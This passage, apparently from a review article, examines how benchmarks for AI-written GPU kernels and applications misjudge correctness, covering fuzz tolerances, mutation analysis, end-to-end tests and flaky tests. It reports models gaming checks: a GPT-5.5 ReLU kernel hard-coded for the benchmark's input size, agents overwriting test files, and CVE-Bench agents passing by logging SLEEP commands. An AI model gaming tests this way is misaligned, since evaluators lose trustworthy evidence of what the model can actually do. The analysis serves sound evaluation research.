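That is fair, but the experiment can't detect the faults discussed here, because all 100 trials used the same shapes, distribution and tolerance. The agreement is also unsurprising, because a single trial of the softmax task already contains 1.6 billion random numbers, and a second trial adds more of the same kind.

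### How far the check overstates correctness

Zhu and colleagues estimated the effect on real kernels that Lange and colleagues had generated with a system called the AI CUDA Engineer. They sampled three kernels for each level 1 task and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each flaw it found. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the system's kernels. They estimated that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

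The check by hand matters because a faulty test would reject correct kernels, and judging GPU code is difficult. Zhu and colleagues print a kernel for the LayerNorm operation that they consider wrong. Each thread adds up part of a row, and the threads then combine their sums in pairs. According to the paper, the kernel reads uninitialised memory if there are more threads than numbers in the row, but in the printed code every thread first stores its own sum, which is zero if it had nothing to add, so extra threads do no harm. The code's actual weakness is that the repeated halving leaves out some of the sums if the number of threads isn't a power of two.

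The 31-point overstatement also depends on how one reads the specification. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to untested edge cases and memory layouts, but they don't report how many of the rejected kernels would have failed on the prescribed tensors. If a kernel only has to handle those tensors, the overstatement would be smaller. All the kernels came from one system, so the figure may not carry over to other models.

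### Which faults escape

Du and colleagues injected known faults and counted how many the check caught, a technique called mutation analysis. They took correct kernels for 188 level 1 and level 2 problems and made one small change at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus. Their 124 rules for such changes produced 10,303 altered kernels. They removed those that didn't compile, duplicated another or were equivalent to the original, which left 8,253.

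Some of the remaining changes might still be harmless. For instance, swapping the order in which the processor handles independent blocks doesn't affect the result. Other changes are real faults that no comparison of outputs could reveal, such as writing to memory that nothing else uses. It would be unfair to count either kind as a failure of the test, so Du and colleagues counted a fault only if they had a witness for it, a specific input on which the altered kernel fails the comparison and the correct kernel passes. They found witnesses for 7,384 faults and set the other 869 aside.

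KernelBench's five trials caught 6,136 of the witnessed faults and missed 1,248, or 16.9%. The rate varied widely between families of faults:

| Family | Example | Witnessed faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Dividing instead of multiplying | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Swapping rows and columns | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Choosing the wrong element in a tie | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skipping an incomplete last block | 1,735 | 22.9% |
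| Synchronization | Not waiting for other threads | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Storing results in fp16 | 271 | 78.6% |

(The families add up to 7,362 faults, 22 fewer than the paper's total.)

Arithmetic faults are the easiest to catch because they usually change the output almost everywhere. Many boundary faults escape because the official shapes divide evenly into blocks, so the code for an incomplete block never runs. Synchronization faults, in which one thread reads a result before another has finished writing it, often escape on small, regular workloads because the writing thread usually finishes in time.

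The check missed precision faults at nine times the rate of arithmetic faults, but most of that figure comes from a single rule, which converts each result to fp16 before storing it. The check missed 169 of the 183 faults this rule produced, compared with about half of the other 88 precision faults. Rounding to fp16 normally changes a number by at most 0.05%, which is within a 1% tolerance. The inputs that expose these faults probably push the result past 65,504, where fp16 overflows.

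The 16.9% is a share of injected faults, not of accepted kernels. The share of accepted kernels that are wrong depends on how often models make each kind of mistake, and the study offers little evidence about this. Du and colleagues asked a language model for 60 optimised kernels and found three wrong ones: one didn't compile, one crashed and one returned wrong values. The last two fit the families in the table, but two bugs are too few to estimate how often each kind occurs.

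These miss rates also apply only to a tolerance of 0.01. The check would probably miss fewer faults at 0.0001, the setting that Agarwal and colleagues quote for fp32. A language model wrote the kernels that Du and colleagues altered, and all the tests ran on one type of GPU.

It is hard to separate faults missed because of the inputs from faults missed because of the tolerance. For example, leaving out the last product of a matrix multiplication is a boundary fault, but the tolerance hides it. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) argues that the tolerance matters less than what a check tries. Some kernels are wrong at any tolerance, such as one that gives a different answer on each run, or one that returns an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN, the marker for an undefined result. In support, the paper reports that its stricter checker and the usual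 one disagreed 1,487 times in one direction and only 14 times in the other. This is weak evidence, because tightening the tolerance alone would also produce disagreements in one direction.

The effect of the tolerance is clearer when operations are compared. On half of the problems, the check missed less than about 10% of the faults, but on some, mostly transposed convolutions and reductions (operations that combine many numbers into a few), it missed between 40% and 73%. In softmax, 28 faults escaped because of the tolerance, compared with nine in log-softmax, which has nearly the same structure. Taking the logarithm turns an output of 2.5 millionths into about −13, which is far larger in magnitude than the tolerance.

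Du and colleagues repeated the experiment on 48 whole networks from level 3, where a fault in an early layer affects the output only if the later layers don't mask it. The check missed 17.3% of the witnessed faults, which they treat as a minimum because they searched less thoroughly for witnesses. Among all altered kernels that behaved differently, with or without a witness, the check missed about 90% in the image-recognition network VGG-19 but only 11% in ResNet-18, although both networks are deep. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to VGG-19's long chain of similar layers, which can mask a fault, whereas networks with many normalization layers and branches, such as ResNet-18, tend to keep it visible.

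## How can fuzz tests be made stricter without rejecting correct code?

The obvious ways to make KernelBench's check stricter are to test more shapes, use harsher inputs and lower the tolerance, but each can also make the check reject correct kernels. Evaluating a proposed change therefore requires measuring both how many wrong kernels it catches and how many correct ones it rejects.

### Why correct kernels disagree

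Floating-point numbers hold a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in fp32, so adding a small number to a large one can leave the large one unchanged. In fp32, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. Adding 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 from left to right therefore gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Neither order is a bug, but a kernel that uses one will fail a test that compares it with a reference that uses the other.

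Correct kernels can fail when the inputs are large and have mixed signs, because rounding errors grow with the numbers being added, whereas most of the tolerance grows with the result. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 positive numbers of about 300 each. The total is about 1.2 million, so a 1% tolerance allows an error of about 12,000, while the rounding error stays below 300. If half of the numbers are negative instead, they largely cancel, and some outputs are so close to zero that only the fixed allowance of 0.01 remains. The rounding errors are also roughly 0.01, which can be enough to fail the kernel.

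Du and colleagues measured this limit. In a reduction over 4,096 elements, a correct kernel exceeded the tolerance once they scaled mixed-sign inputs by more than about 300. Same-sign inputs stayed within tolerance at far larger scales, because the terms didn't cancel and the tolerance grew with the output. The limit of about 300 applies to that length and a tolerance of 0.01. A tolerance of 0.001 should lower it about tenfold, since rounding errors are proportional to the scale.

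Theory can't easily replace the measurement. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) points out that the worst-case error from reordering a sum is huge on contrived inputs and is a poor guide to the error on ordinary ones.

### More shapes and stranger values

In *The Correctness Illusion*, Sarkar proposes three changes to the usual check. The fuzzer picks random shapes, including awkward sizes such as 3 and 1,025. The reference computes in fp64, which has about 16 digits, so nearly all the rounding error comes from the kernel under test. Each combination of operation and data type gets its own tolerance. The revised check caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After one more pair of kernels was added, it gave the same verdicts on five types of GPU.

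Sarkar planted the bugs, so the check may only be good at finding mistakes its designer had in mind. Fifteen correct kernels are also too few to rule out false rejections. A check that wrongly rejected one correct kernel in ten would still pass all 15 about a fifth of the time.

*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) compares ways of choosing the inputs, using ten faulty and 16 correct kernels with eight test cases each:

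| Inputs | Cases caught, faulty kernels | Cases rejected, correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Small sizes (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Extreme values, including NaN and infinity | 99% | 94% |

Testing small sizes has no downside and exposes the softmax padding bugs. The 99% in the last row is nearly meaningless, because a check that rejected everything would score 100%. Sarkar's checker counts any NaN in the output as a failure, even if the reference produces the same NaN, so it rejects correct kernels as well as faulty ones.

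A better rule is to compare where the NaNs and infinities appear. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* does this, and skips any input that the reference can't run. It found that 39.5% of 2,638 kernels accepted by another system failed at least one test that involves no tolerance. Most of the failing kernels returned an ordinary number where the reference gives NaN or infinity, and without the test for this, the failure rate drops to 8.7%. Whether those kernels are wrong depends on the specification. The paper argues that a drop-in replacement for a PyTorch operation must treat NaN as PyTorch does, but a kernel's author may never have meant to support inputs that involve NaN or infinity.

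### Scaling the inputs

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep the input shapes and change the values. They run each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and reject it if any run fails. These factors are far below the limit of 300.

Negating the inputs caught the most faults. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged if the tensor had exactly the size used in the benchmark, and ran correct code for any other size. The kernel passed the original test because the inputs were all positive, and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. It would also have passed a fuzzer that varied only the shapes, but negating the benchmark's inputs exposes the fault.

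Zhang and colleagues deliberately don't vary the shapes, for much the same reason that KernelBench fixes them. If a kernel's loop always runs 64 times, for instance, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in fast memory. Sarkar's fuzzer would reject that kernel if it failed at other lengths, so the two methods differ more in what the task requires than in how they test it.

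Du and colleagues tested the new protocol on their injected faults, and it caught 8.5 percentage points more of them than the official check did. The scaled inputs added 4.0 points, and lowering the fp32 tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 added 4.5. Scaling inputs cannot expose a fault that appears only with a different shape or arrangement of values.

One incorrect kernel that still passed shows why the arrangement of input values matters. The task multiplies each column of a 32,768 × 32,768 table of predictions by its own target, either 1 or −1, and later averages a loss over the whole table. A kernel by Kimi K2.6 multiplied each row by a target instead. When the inputs are independent random numbers, the two averages are almost identical, even if the inputs are scaled.

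Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of 453 fast kernels that had passed. Both models flagged six kernels, including this one, and manual review confirmed that four of the six were wrong. Eight more, flagged by only one of the models, contained incorrect algebra whose effect stayed within the tolerance.

### How small can the tolerance be?

The tolerance of 0.001 in KernelBench-Verified is stricter than the original 0.01 but looser than the 0.0001 that KernelBench now uses for fp32. Zhang and colleagues argue that 0.0001 rejects correct kernels. Rounding errors go up as often as down, so they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of additions. For a million additions, the paper estimates an error of about 0.00012, rising to 0.0006 after several such steps. (It uses a rounding unit of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, twice the actual value of 2⁻²⁴, so the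 first figure should be nearer 0.00006.)

The choice of tolerance greatly affects scores. On single operations, GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the tasks at 0.001 and 83% at 0.0001, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 83% at both, so GPT-5.5's 16-point lead disappears. GPT-5.5's average speed also rises from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's, because the stricter tolerance mostly removes large reductions, on which its kernels were slow. The correctness of the rejected kernels is inferred from the rounding estimate, and some of them may be inaccurate.

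*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each operation, because harmless errors differ so much between operations. The method runs a correct kernel many times, records the largest error in each run, finds the value that 95% of these errors stay below, and multiplies it by 1.5. For one attention kernel in fp16, this lowered the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.000023.

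Across seven faulty kernels, the share of cases caught rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, but 20 of 1,882 cases with correct kernels were also rejected, up from none. Even this 1.1% rate matters, because a fuzz test runs many cases and a single failure is enough to fail the kernel. If the rejections were spread evenly, a correct kernel would have about a 27% chance of failing at least one of 30 cases. In practice they cluster in a few operations, so the chance is higher for those operations and lower for the rest.

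*A Contract-Grade Verifier* instead derives the tolerance for reordered sums from theory, as roughly 4ε√N times the scale of the data, where ε is the rounding unit and N is the number of terms. This method works even for an operation that nobody has tested before. To check for false rejections, Shah and Shrestha ran seven of their own kernels, and all passed. However, the test of different shapes applied to only one of the seven, so these results are little evidence of whether that test is fair. They also examined 31 kernels that KernelBench's check accepted and theirs rejected. They judged that 16 were broken and that the verdict on 8 depended on the choice of tolerance, and they treated the other 7 as out of scope.

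### Discarding unfair inputs

To avoid inputs so harsh that correct code fails, Du and colleagues keep a kernel for each problem that they have already checked against the reference. They run this kernel on each new input before using it, and discard the input if the kernel fails the comparison.

Other checks screen inputs less thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues run only the PyTorch reference and drop a scaling if it produces NaN, infinity or an error, which removed 2 of 1,000 combinations. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a system that writes and improves kernels, tests them on unfamiliar shapes and extreme values but never penalizes a kernel when the reference fails. These rules remove inputs that have no usable answer, but not inputs on which two correct kernels disagree.

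To show the danger, Du and colleagues rebuilt Sarkar's fuzzer with magnitudes spread over a factor of a million. It caught 86.2% of the injected faults but rejected correct kernels 107 times, all at the top of that range. This is evidence against only the rebuilt version, which Du and colleagues based on the paper. They state that no code was available, but Sarkar's paper links to public code. By default, Sarkar's fuzzer draws values between −10 and 10, far from the limit. Du and colleagues had made a similar mistake with KernelBench-Verified. They first guessed that it scaled its large inputs by 10,000, saw correct kernels fail, and then found that the real factor was 3.

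The safeguard also depends on which correct kernel is used for checking. Du and colleagues use simple kernels written by a language model. A heavily optimised kernel may add numbers in a different order and fail on an input that the simple one passes. Several correct kernels, written in different styles, would make a better filter than one.

### Choosing two inputs

After screening the inputs, Du and colleagues recorded which faults each input exposes. Choosing a small test suite then becomes a covering problem, which can be approached by picking the input that exposes the most faults, then repeatedly adding the one that exposes the most of those remaining.

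| Inputs per problem | All faults | Held-out faults |
|---|---|---|
| Five random (official) | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| One chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| Two chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Three chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Five chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

The inputs in the last column were chosen using half of each problem's faults and scored on the other half. The result is good but not independent, because the same rules were used to inject the faults in both halves. The 100% is also partly guaranteed by the setup, because a fault was counted only if some known input exposed it.

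The best pair is usually one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. The random input is still necessary because it alone caught 90 of the faults. If most of a tensor is zero, a kernel that reads the wrong element will usually read another zero, so the mistake doesn't show.

A language model wrote the targeted inputs. Du and colleagues varied the information they gave the model and measured how many of 1,154 faults missed by the official inputs its inputs caught. With only a warning that tests may miss subtle bugs, the model's inputs caught 42.9% of the faults. With a list of fault families and the safe range of magnitudes, they caught 61.0%, though the model also had more attempts per problem in this version. With the code of ten actual faults, they caught fewer, 57.3%, apparently because the model concentrated on those ten.

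### References that fail their own check

Du and colleagues could not get any kernel to pass the check on two of KernelBench's whole-network problems. They ran each problem's official reference in both fp32 and fp64, and the results differed by more than the tolerance. One problem, based on the Mamba-2 architecture, exponentiates running sums of unbounded random numbers, and its outputs reach 10²⁰. In the other, a U-Net with softmax layers, the error reached 0.74.

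A kernel that computed the exact answer would fail on these two problems, because passing requires reproducing the reference's rounding errors. KernelBench-Verified includes both because its filter checks for NaN and infinity, and 10²⁰ is neither. Running every reference at higher precision before publishing a benchmark would find such cases with little effort.

Zhang and colleagues also removed three of the benchmark's constant-output problems, whose references return zero for any input. One reference takes the maximum of each row, which leaves one number per row, and then subtracts the average of that single number, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5's code output the zeros directly and appeared to run up to 235 times faster than PyTorch.

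### Checking with exact numbers

Rounding causes trouble only if the check uses floating-point numbers. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a tool, Dirigo, that treats the values as exact real numbers, so the order of a sum doesn't affect the result. Dirigo picks one element of the output, writes out the formula each program uses to compute it, and uses a solver to look for an input that makes the two formulas differ.

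Deliberately chosen inputs find faults that random inputs almost never reach. In one kernel, a loop stops too early and adds up only half of a column. The kernel then applies the activation function GELU, which turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero. With the official inputs, both the full sum and the half sum are strongly negative, so the correct and faulty outputs agree to within 0.0005 across 400,000 simulated elements, but inputs that produce positive sums reveal the bug.

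Dirigo found 600 faulty kernels among 6,988 that had passed KernelBench's check. Of these, 226 gave wrong results, and Biberstein and colleagues confirmed each case by running the original programs on the solver's input. They left out another 221 differences they couldn't confirm. The other 374 faulty kernels broke the rules of GPU programming, for example through synchronization faults. Dirigo gave no verdict on 3,047 kernels because it ran out of time or doesn't support some of their instructions. It also can't detect precision faults, the kind KernelBench's check misses most often, because it calculates with exact numbers, which have no rounding errors.

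*Mirage* (2024), a system that searches for faster tensor programs, runs random tests in finite fields, where arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime and never rounds. Repeating the tests makes the chance of accepting a wrong program as small as desired. This guarantee covers only programs built from linear operations, division and limited use of exponentials.

The same problem arises when a tool translates code from one language to another. *Guided Tensor Lifting* (2025) translates C programs into TACO, a language for tensor operations, and compares the two versions using rational numbers, since many useful optimisations change the floating-point result. *mlirSynth* (2023) converts low-level programs into a higher-level form and allows a small difference between outputs. For eight programs, its checker found no error within an hour but couldn't finish the proof, so *mlirSynth* instead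 proves that the versions agree on integers. This rules out a wrong formula but doesn't cover accumulated rounding.

### When several outputs are correct

Some tasks have more than one correct output, so a test shouldn't require a match with a single reference at any precision. For example, if two routes between cities tie for shortest, a program may return either. The oracle should check that the returned route exists and has the minimum length.

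Quantization, which stores numbers in as few as four or eight bits, raises a similar problem. A value near the boundary between two storage levels can reasonably be rounded to either, and the gap between levels may exceed a normal tolerance. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole outputs on its quantization tasks. It limits the angle between the kernel's output and the reference output, their relative difference and their root-mean-square error. The limit on relative difference is 5% to 10%, depending on the task. These averages allow harmless differences but can also hide a few badly wrong elements. None of the 30 attempts to generate a kernel for these tasks passed.

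The acceptable error also depends on where the kernel runs. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated kernel that added partial sums in a varying order and rounded them differently from the original. The error in each call was tiny, so the kernel passed every unit test. Inside a language model, the errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of generated tokens until the model scored worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same errors might have gone unnoticed in a shorter text or a model with fewer layers, so no tolerance set for the kernel alone could have determined whether it was accurate enough.

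## What do end-to-end tests add, and where do they err?

Many software faults appear only when the parts run together, as when rounding errors built up inside a language model. End-to-end tests look for these faults by running the finished program as a user would.

For a web application, a script usually controls the browser through a tool such as Selenium or Playwright. For a command-line program, the test runs a command and checks the printed output, any files the program wrote and the exit code (a number that indicates success or failure).

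End-to-end tests don't depend on how the code is organised. Suppose an online shop should take 10% off orders above $100. A unit test might call a function named `apply_discount`, and it fails if the agent chose another name or did the calculation inside a larger function. An end-to-end test puts $120 of goods in the basket and checks that the page shows a total of $108, however the discount is implemented. If it also checks the payment, it catches an application that displays $108 but charges the card $120.

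OpenAI's SWE-Lancer grades code with end-to-end tests. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent benchmarks, describes it as a set of more than 1,400 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, with total payouts of over $1 million. The coding jobs range from small bug fixes to features worth $32,000, and experienced engineers verified the tests three times. (In separate management tasks, the model picks the best of several technical proposals and is graded against the original manager's choice.) These checks can catch a test that contradicts the job description, but they don't protect the test files, which Zhu and colleagues found an agent could overwrite.

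### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, went further and removed the original code altogether. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent gets a compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the program's documentation. It must then write a program that behaves identically, using any programming language but no internet access. The originals range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg.

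Unit tests written for the original code would be almost useless here because the agents' programs were built so differently. In half of the runs, the agent chose a different language from the original's. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals.

Yang and colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate the tests:

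1. The agent explores the original program, with access to its source code, documentation and existing tests.
2. It runs the program on varied inputs and turns the observed behaviour into assertions. It keeps adding tests to reach lines of source code that the earlier ones missed.
3. A linter, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns, flags weak assertions, and the agent revises them.
4. Each remaining test runs on the original program and on a dummy, a trivially incorrect program. The pipeline discards any test that the original doesn't pass every time, and any test that the dummy passes.

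This produces a median of 770 tests per task. The method resembles fuzz testing because a reference program supplies the right answers, but the suite stores those answers in advance and checks them through the command line.

Step 4 runs the tests on the original to catch those that would reject a perfect copy, and on the dummy to catch those that a program can pass without doing the task. For example, if a tool counts the lines in a file, a test that checks only the exit code would accept a program that prints nothing. Before the final run, the dummy passed 3.7% of a task's tests on average, compared with 18.5% when Yang and colleagues left out the linter.

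A dummy is easy to reject, though. A test that looks for "3" anywhere in the output passes step 4 because it fails a program that prints nothing, but it also accepts the wrong answer 13. The linter flags short text matches for this reason. Subtler mistakes can get past both checks, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a program can pass every test and still differ from the original on other inputs. It can also be far slower, because the tests don't measure speed or memory use. They call the score a "lower bound" on correctness, but it seems to be an upper bound, because if failures are conclusive and passes are not, the score can only be too high.

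It is harder to tell whether failures are conclusive. Yang and colleagues argue that the tests can't be overspecified, because the agent can run the original on any input. Their audit found no test that uses an undocumented command or option. But the agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, which the tested agent can't see, so a test may target a rare case that nobody would think to try from outside. Yang and colleagues count this as part of the difficulty, which is consistent with a specification that demands identical behaviour, including the original's bugs. A low score may then reflect incomplete probing of the original more than poor programming.

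None of the nine models tested in May 2026 passed every test on any task. GPT-5.5 later solved the first one, cmatrix, according to the notes to the data company Snorkel AI's interview with Yang.

### What the Vetted version changed

The later version, *ProgramBench Vetted*, comes from a company called Vetto, not Meta. It has 50 tasks in the same format. Vetto built it after auditing the original dataset and finding duplicate tests, faulty environments, unfair tests and ways to exploit the grading.

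Five models now generate the tests for each program, in up to 15 attempts in total. As before, the original must pass and the dummy must fail. A further step removes tests that repeat or contain one another. Other agents look for leaks in the environment and try to cheat, and agents that Vetto calls "doctors" repair the faults. If the repairs keep failing, a person takes over, and people make the final decision on each task.

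Duplicate tests matter because a program earns partial credit for each test it passes. Suppose 40 of 100 tests check slightly different versions of the help text. A copy that only prints the help text scores 40%. If a reviewer cuts those 40 tests to five, the same copy scores 5 out of 65, or about 8%. Removing duplicates doesn't change the share of fully solved tasks, because a program that passes one of two equivalent tests also passes the other.

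### Routes that no test takes

An end-to-end test follows one route through a program and misses faults on the others, so Zhu and colleagues recommend covering every branch of the user's workflow. The number of routes grows quickly. If a shop accepts members and guests, cards and invoices, and orders with or without a coupon, there are eight ways to check out, and three delivery options make it 24. A suite with a single test, in which a member buys one item by card, covers one of those 24 routes.

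Applications built by coding agents are most likely to fail when features are used together. In *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), agents built 32 web applications through ten successive requests each. After every follow-up request, three browser tests checked the new feature, one checked that it worked with an earlier feature, and one repeated an earlier test. Across the 14 models, the tests of combined features consistently had the lowest scores. A suite that tested each feature only separately would therefore have overstated how well the applications worked. *EvoWeb*'s suite can still miss damage to earlier features, because it repeats only one earlier test after each follow-up request.

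Lenient scoring can let faults through even on the routes that the tests take. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold et al., 2026) splits each workflow into steps and passes it if at least 90% of them succeed, so that trivial errors don't fail the whole workflow. A ten-step workflow can therefore pass with one failed step, even if that step was meant to save the user's data, while a nine-step workflow fails if any step does, because eight out of nine is only 89%.

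### Checking a trace instead of the effect

Some tests look for a sign that something happened without checking that it did. CVE-Bench, which measures how well agents can attack vulnerable websites, had this problem with time-based SQL injection. In this attack, the attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input field but can't see the database's answers, so they add an instruction such as "if the password starts with A, wait five seconds" and time the reply. The command that makes the database wait is `SLEEP`.

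One check in CVE-Bench counted an attack as successful if a `SLEEP` command appeared in the database's log. A query can contain that command without the database executing it, so agents could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5%, apparently in percentage points. Another check was meant to confirm that the agent had made the website contact a forbidden server, but it recorded only that something had contacted the server, which agents could do directly. Success rates fell by 10% after Zhu and colleagues prevented this.

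CVE-Bench grades an agent's actions rather than code it writes, but tests of written code can go wrong in the same way. If a test submits an order and only looks for the message "Order saved", an application that shows the message but stores nothing will pass. A test can check that the order was stored by reloading the page and looking for it, or by reading the database.

### Working pages that the test can't find

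An automated browser script usually uses a selector to find the button it needs to click. A selector is a rule that identifies part of a page by its class, label or position. For example, `button.primary` finds buttons with the class "primary". If a developer renames the class, the button still works for a person, but the script can't find it and the test fails.

OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer, uses live websites for some of its tasks. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. They report that this understated the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. Thirteen out of 46 is 28%, so the agent could have lost that much only if it would otherwise have solved every broken task. It is safer to read the figure as the most an agent could lose.

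OSWorld, like CVE-Bench, grades the actions an agent takes. Interface differences are arguably a worse problem when grading applications that agents write, because each agent designs its own pages and the layouts differ from the start. End-to-end tests avoid depending on function names, but they can depend on button labels instead. For example, a test that looks for a "Log in" button fails an application whose button is labelled "Sign in".

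One remedy is to prescribe those names in the specification. According to Nukrai and colleagues, tasks in an earlier benchmark, Web-Bench, often specify such implementation details. This makes the tests fair, but it leaves the agent less to decide and makes the instructions unlike an ordinary user's request. EvoWeb's requests specify only the application's behaviour and, where a test needs exact values, its initial data.

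### Letting a model do the clicking

The alternative is to replace the script with a browser agent, a model that looks at the page and decides where to click. The agent needs no fixed selectors, so it should be able to handle a button labelled "Sign in". Tran and colleagues chose a browser agent for Vibe Code Bench for this lack of fixed selectors. Each workflow in the benchmark consists of plain instructions such as "create an account with this email address". Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries them out and judges whether each step succeeded. People review the workflows in advance, partly to make sure that each one tests only what the specification asks for.

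The model's own mistakes then become grading errors. *WebCraftBench* (2026) points out that a check can fail because the application is broken or because the browser agent couldn't operate it. In Vibe Code Bench, a workflow also fails if the browser agent runs out of time before it returns a verdict. The choice of model matters a great deal. When Tran and colleagues compared evaluators in pairs, agreement on individual steps ranged from 31.8% to 93.6%.

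Several teams have compared a browser agent's verdicts with human judgement and report agreement of around 90%. *TeleGen* (2026) used WebVoyager, the browser agent behind the earlier web-application benchmark WebGen-Bench, which reported 86–94% agreement. A person judged 60 of the TeleGen cases without seeing WebVoyager's verdicts, and agreed with 28 of 30 passes and 26 of 30 failures. The agent therefore erred in both directions, and these errors partly cancel in the overall score. It had passed 493 of 647 cases, or 76%. Correcting for the sample's error rates would lower that to about 74%, even though roughly one verdict in twelve was wrong. These rates are uncertain because the sample had only 30 passes and 30 failures.

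An automatic verifier that usually agrees with humans on single steps can still misjudge steps in many tasks. In *LongWebBench* (2026), the verifier matched human labels on 89% of 455 steps from 97 tasks, or nearly five steps per task. If the errors were independent, it would judge every step correctly in about six in ten tasks. Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would raise that share. The human reviewers worked from traces of the browser sessions, so they may have missed some of the same things as the verifier.

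### Part of the work or all of it

End-to-end benchmarks often run many tests per task, and the score can change greatly depending on how much credit a program gets for passing most of them. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) presents 101 assignments in a simulated software company, where the agent must gather requirements from some of its 26 simulated colleagues before it writes any code. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven and GPT-6 Astra completed eight, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026).

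We should expect a large gap when a task has many parts. If an assignment has ten requirements and an agent meets each with a probability of 63%, independently of the others, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 79% per requirement, it would meet all ten about 9% of the time. Xuan ran a very similar experiment, giving GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of completed assignments didn't change. The extra information evidently helped on assignments that still failed for other reasons.

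The share of completed assignments is closer to what an employer gets without further human work, because a customer can't use a shop whose payment page is broken, however many other pages work. The partial score, the share of tests passed, is better for detecting progress, as the 16-point improvement shows, but it treats all tests as equally important. Yang and colleagues warn that one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and recommend the partial score only for comparing models. They also report the share of tasks on which a model passes at least 95% of tests, which was 3% for Claude Opus 4.7. On a task with 770 tests, that threshold allows 38 failures, enough to hide a missing feature.

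All-or-nothing scoring is also much more sensitive to bad tests than partial scoring. If one test in 1,000 wrongly rejects correct programs, partial scores hardly change, but a task with 770 tests has a 54% chance of containing at least one such test, and then no correct program can pass.

Partial scores have a different weakness in end-to-end testing, where one fault can block every step after it. If the sign-up page is broken, every workflow that begins by creating an account fails, even if the rest of the application works. In Vibe Code Bench, an application that doesn't start fails all of its workflows. Two applications with one bug each can therefore score 0% and 90%, depending on where the bug is. These scores may reflect what a user experiences, but they are a poor measure of how much of the code is right.

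EvoWeb's main score, called Grade, is a compromise between the two approaches. It averages the results for hypothetical users who give up once a request scores below their threshold, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose three successive requests score 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9. A user whose threshold is 0.6 or lower continues through all three, for an average of 0.83. A user with a higher threshold gives up after the second, so the third counts as zero and the average is 0.53. Weighting these averages by the share of thresholds they cover, 60% and 40%, gives a Grade of 0.71. An early failure lowers Grade more than a late one, and the score doesn't depend on a single pass mark. But the calculation assumes that every threshold is equally common among users, and Nukrai and colleagues had no data on how tolerant real users are.

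## Why can the same code pass one run and fail the next?

Most of the grading errors described so far recur every time the test is run. A flaky test, however, can pass and fail on the same code, so its verdict depends partly on chance. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree.

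### What changes between runs

When the same test gives different results on the same code, something else must differ between the runs, often timing. Suppose a test saves a record, waits half a second and checks that the record exists. The test passes on an idle machine, where the save takes 0.1 seconds, but fails on a busy one, where it takes 0.7 seconds. This cause, known as async wait, accounted for 18 of the 53 repaired tests in *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025), more than any other.

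Concurrency was the second most common cause, with 13 tests. For example, two threads may each read a counter at 5, add one and write back 6, leaving it at 6 instead of 7. This is called a race condition, and it happens only if the second thread reads the counter before the first has written to it. The bug may be in the test or in the code being tested.

Test order can change the result when tests share state. If one test switches the program's language to French and doesn't switch it back, a later test that expects an English message fails, though it would pass if it ran first. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review, cites an early study of repairs in 51 open-source projects, where order dependency caused 12% of the flakiness. In Python, the language of SWE-bench, order dependency was the main cause of flakiness in earlier work cited by *Detecting and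 Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025). These findings depend on how researchers look for flaky tests. Studies of repairs, for example, cover only the tests that somebody noticed and managed to fix.

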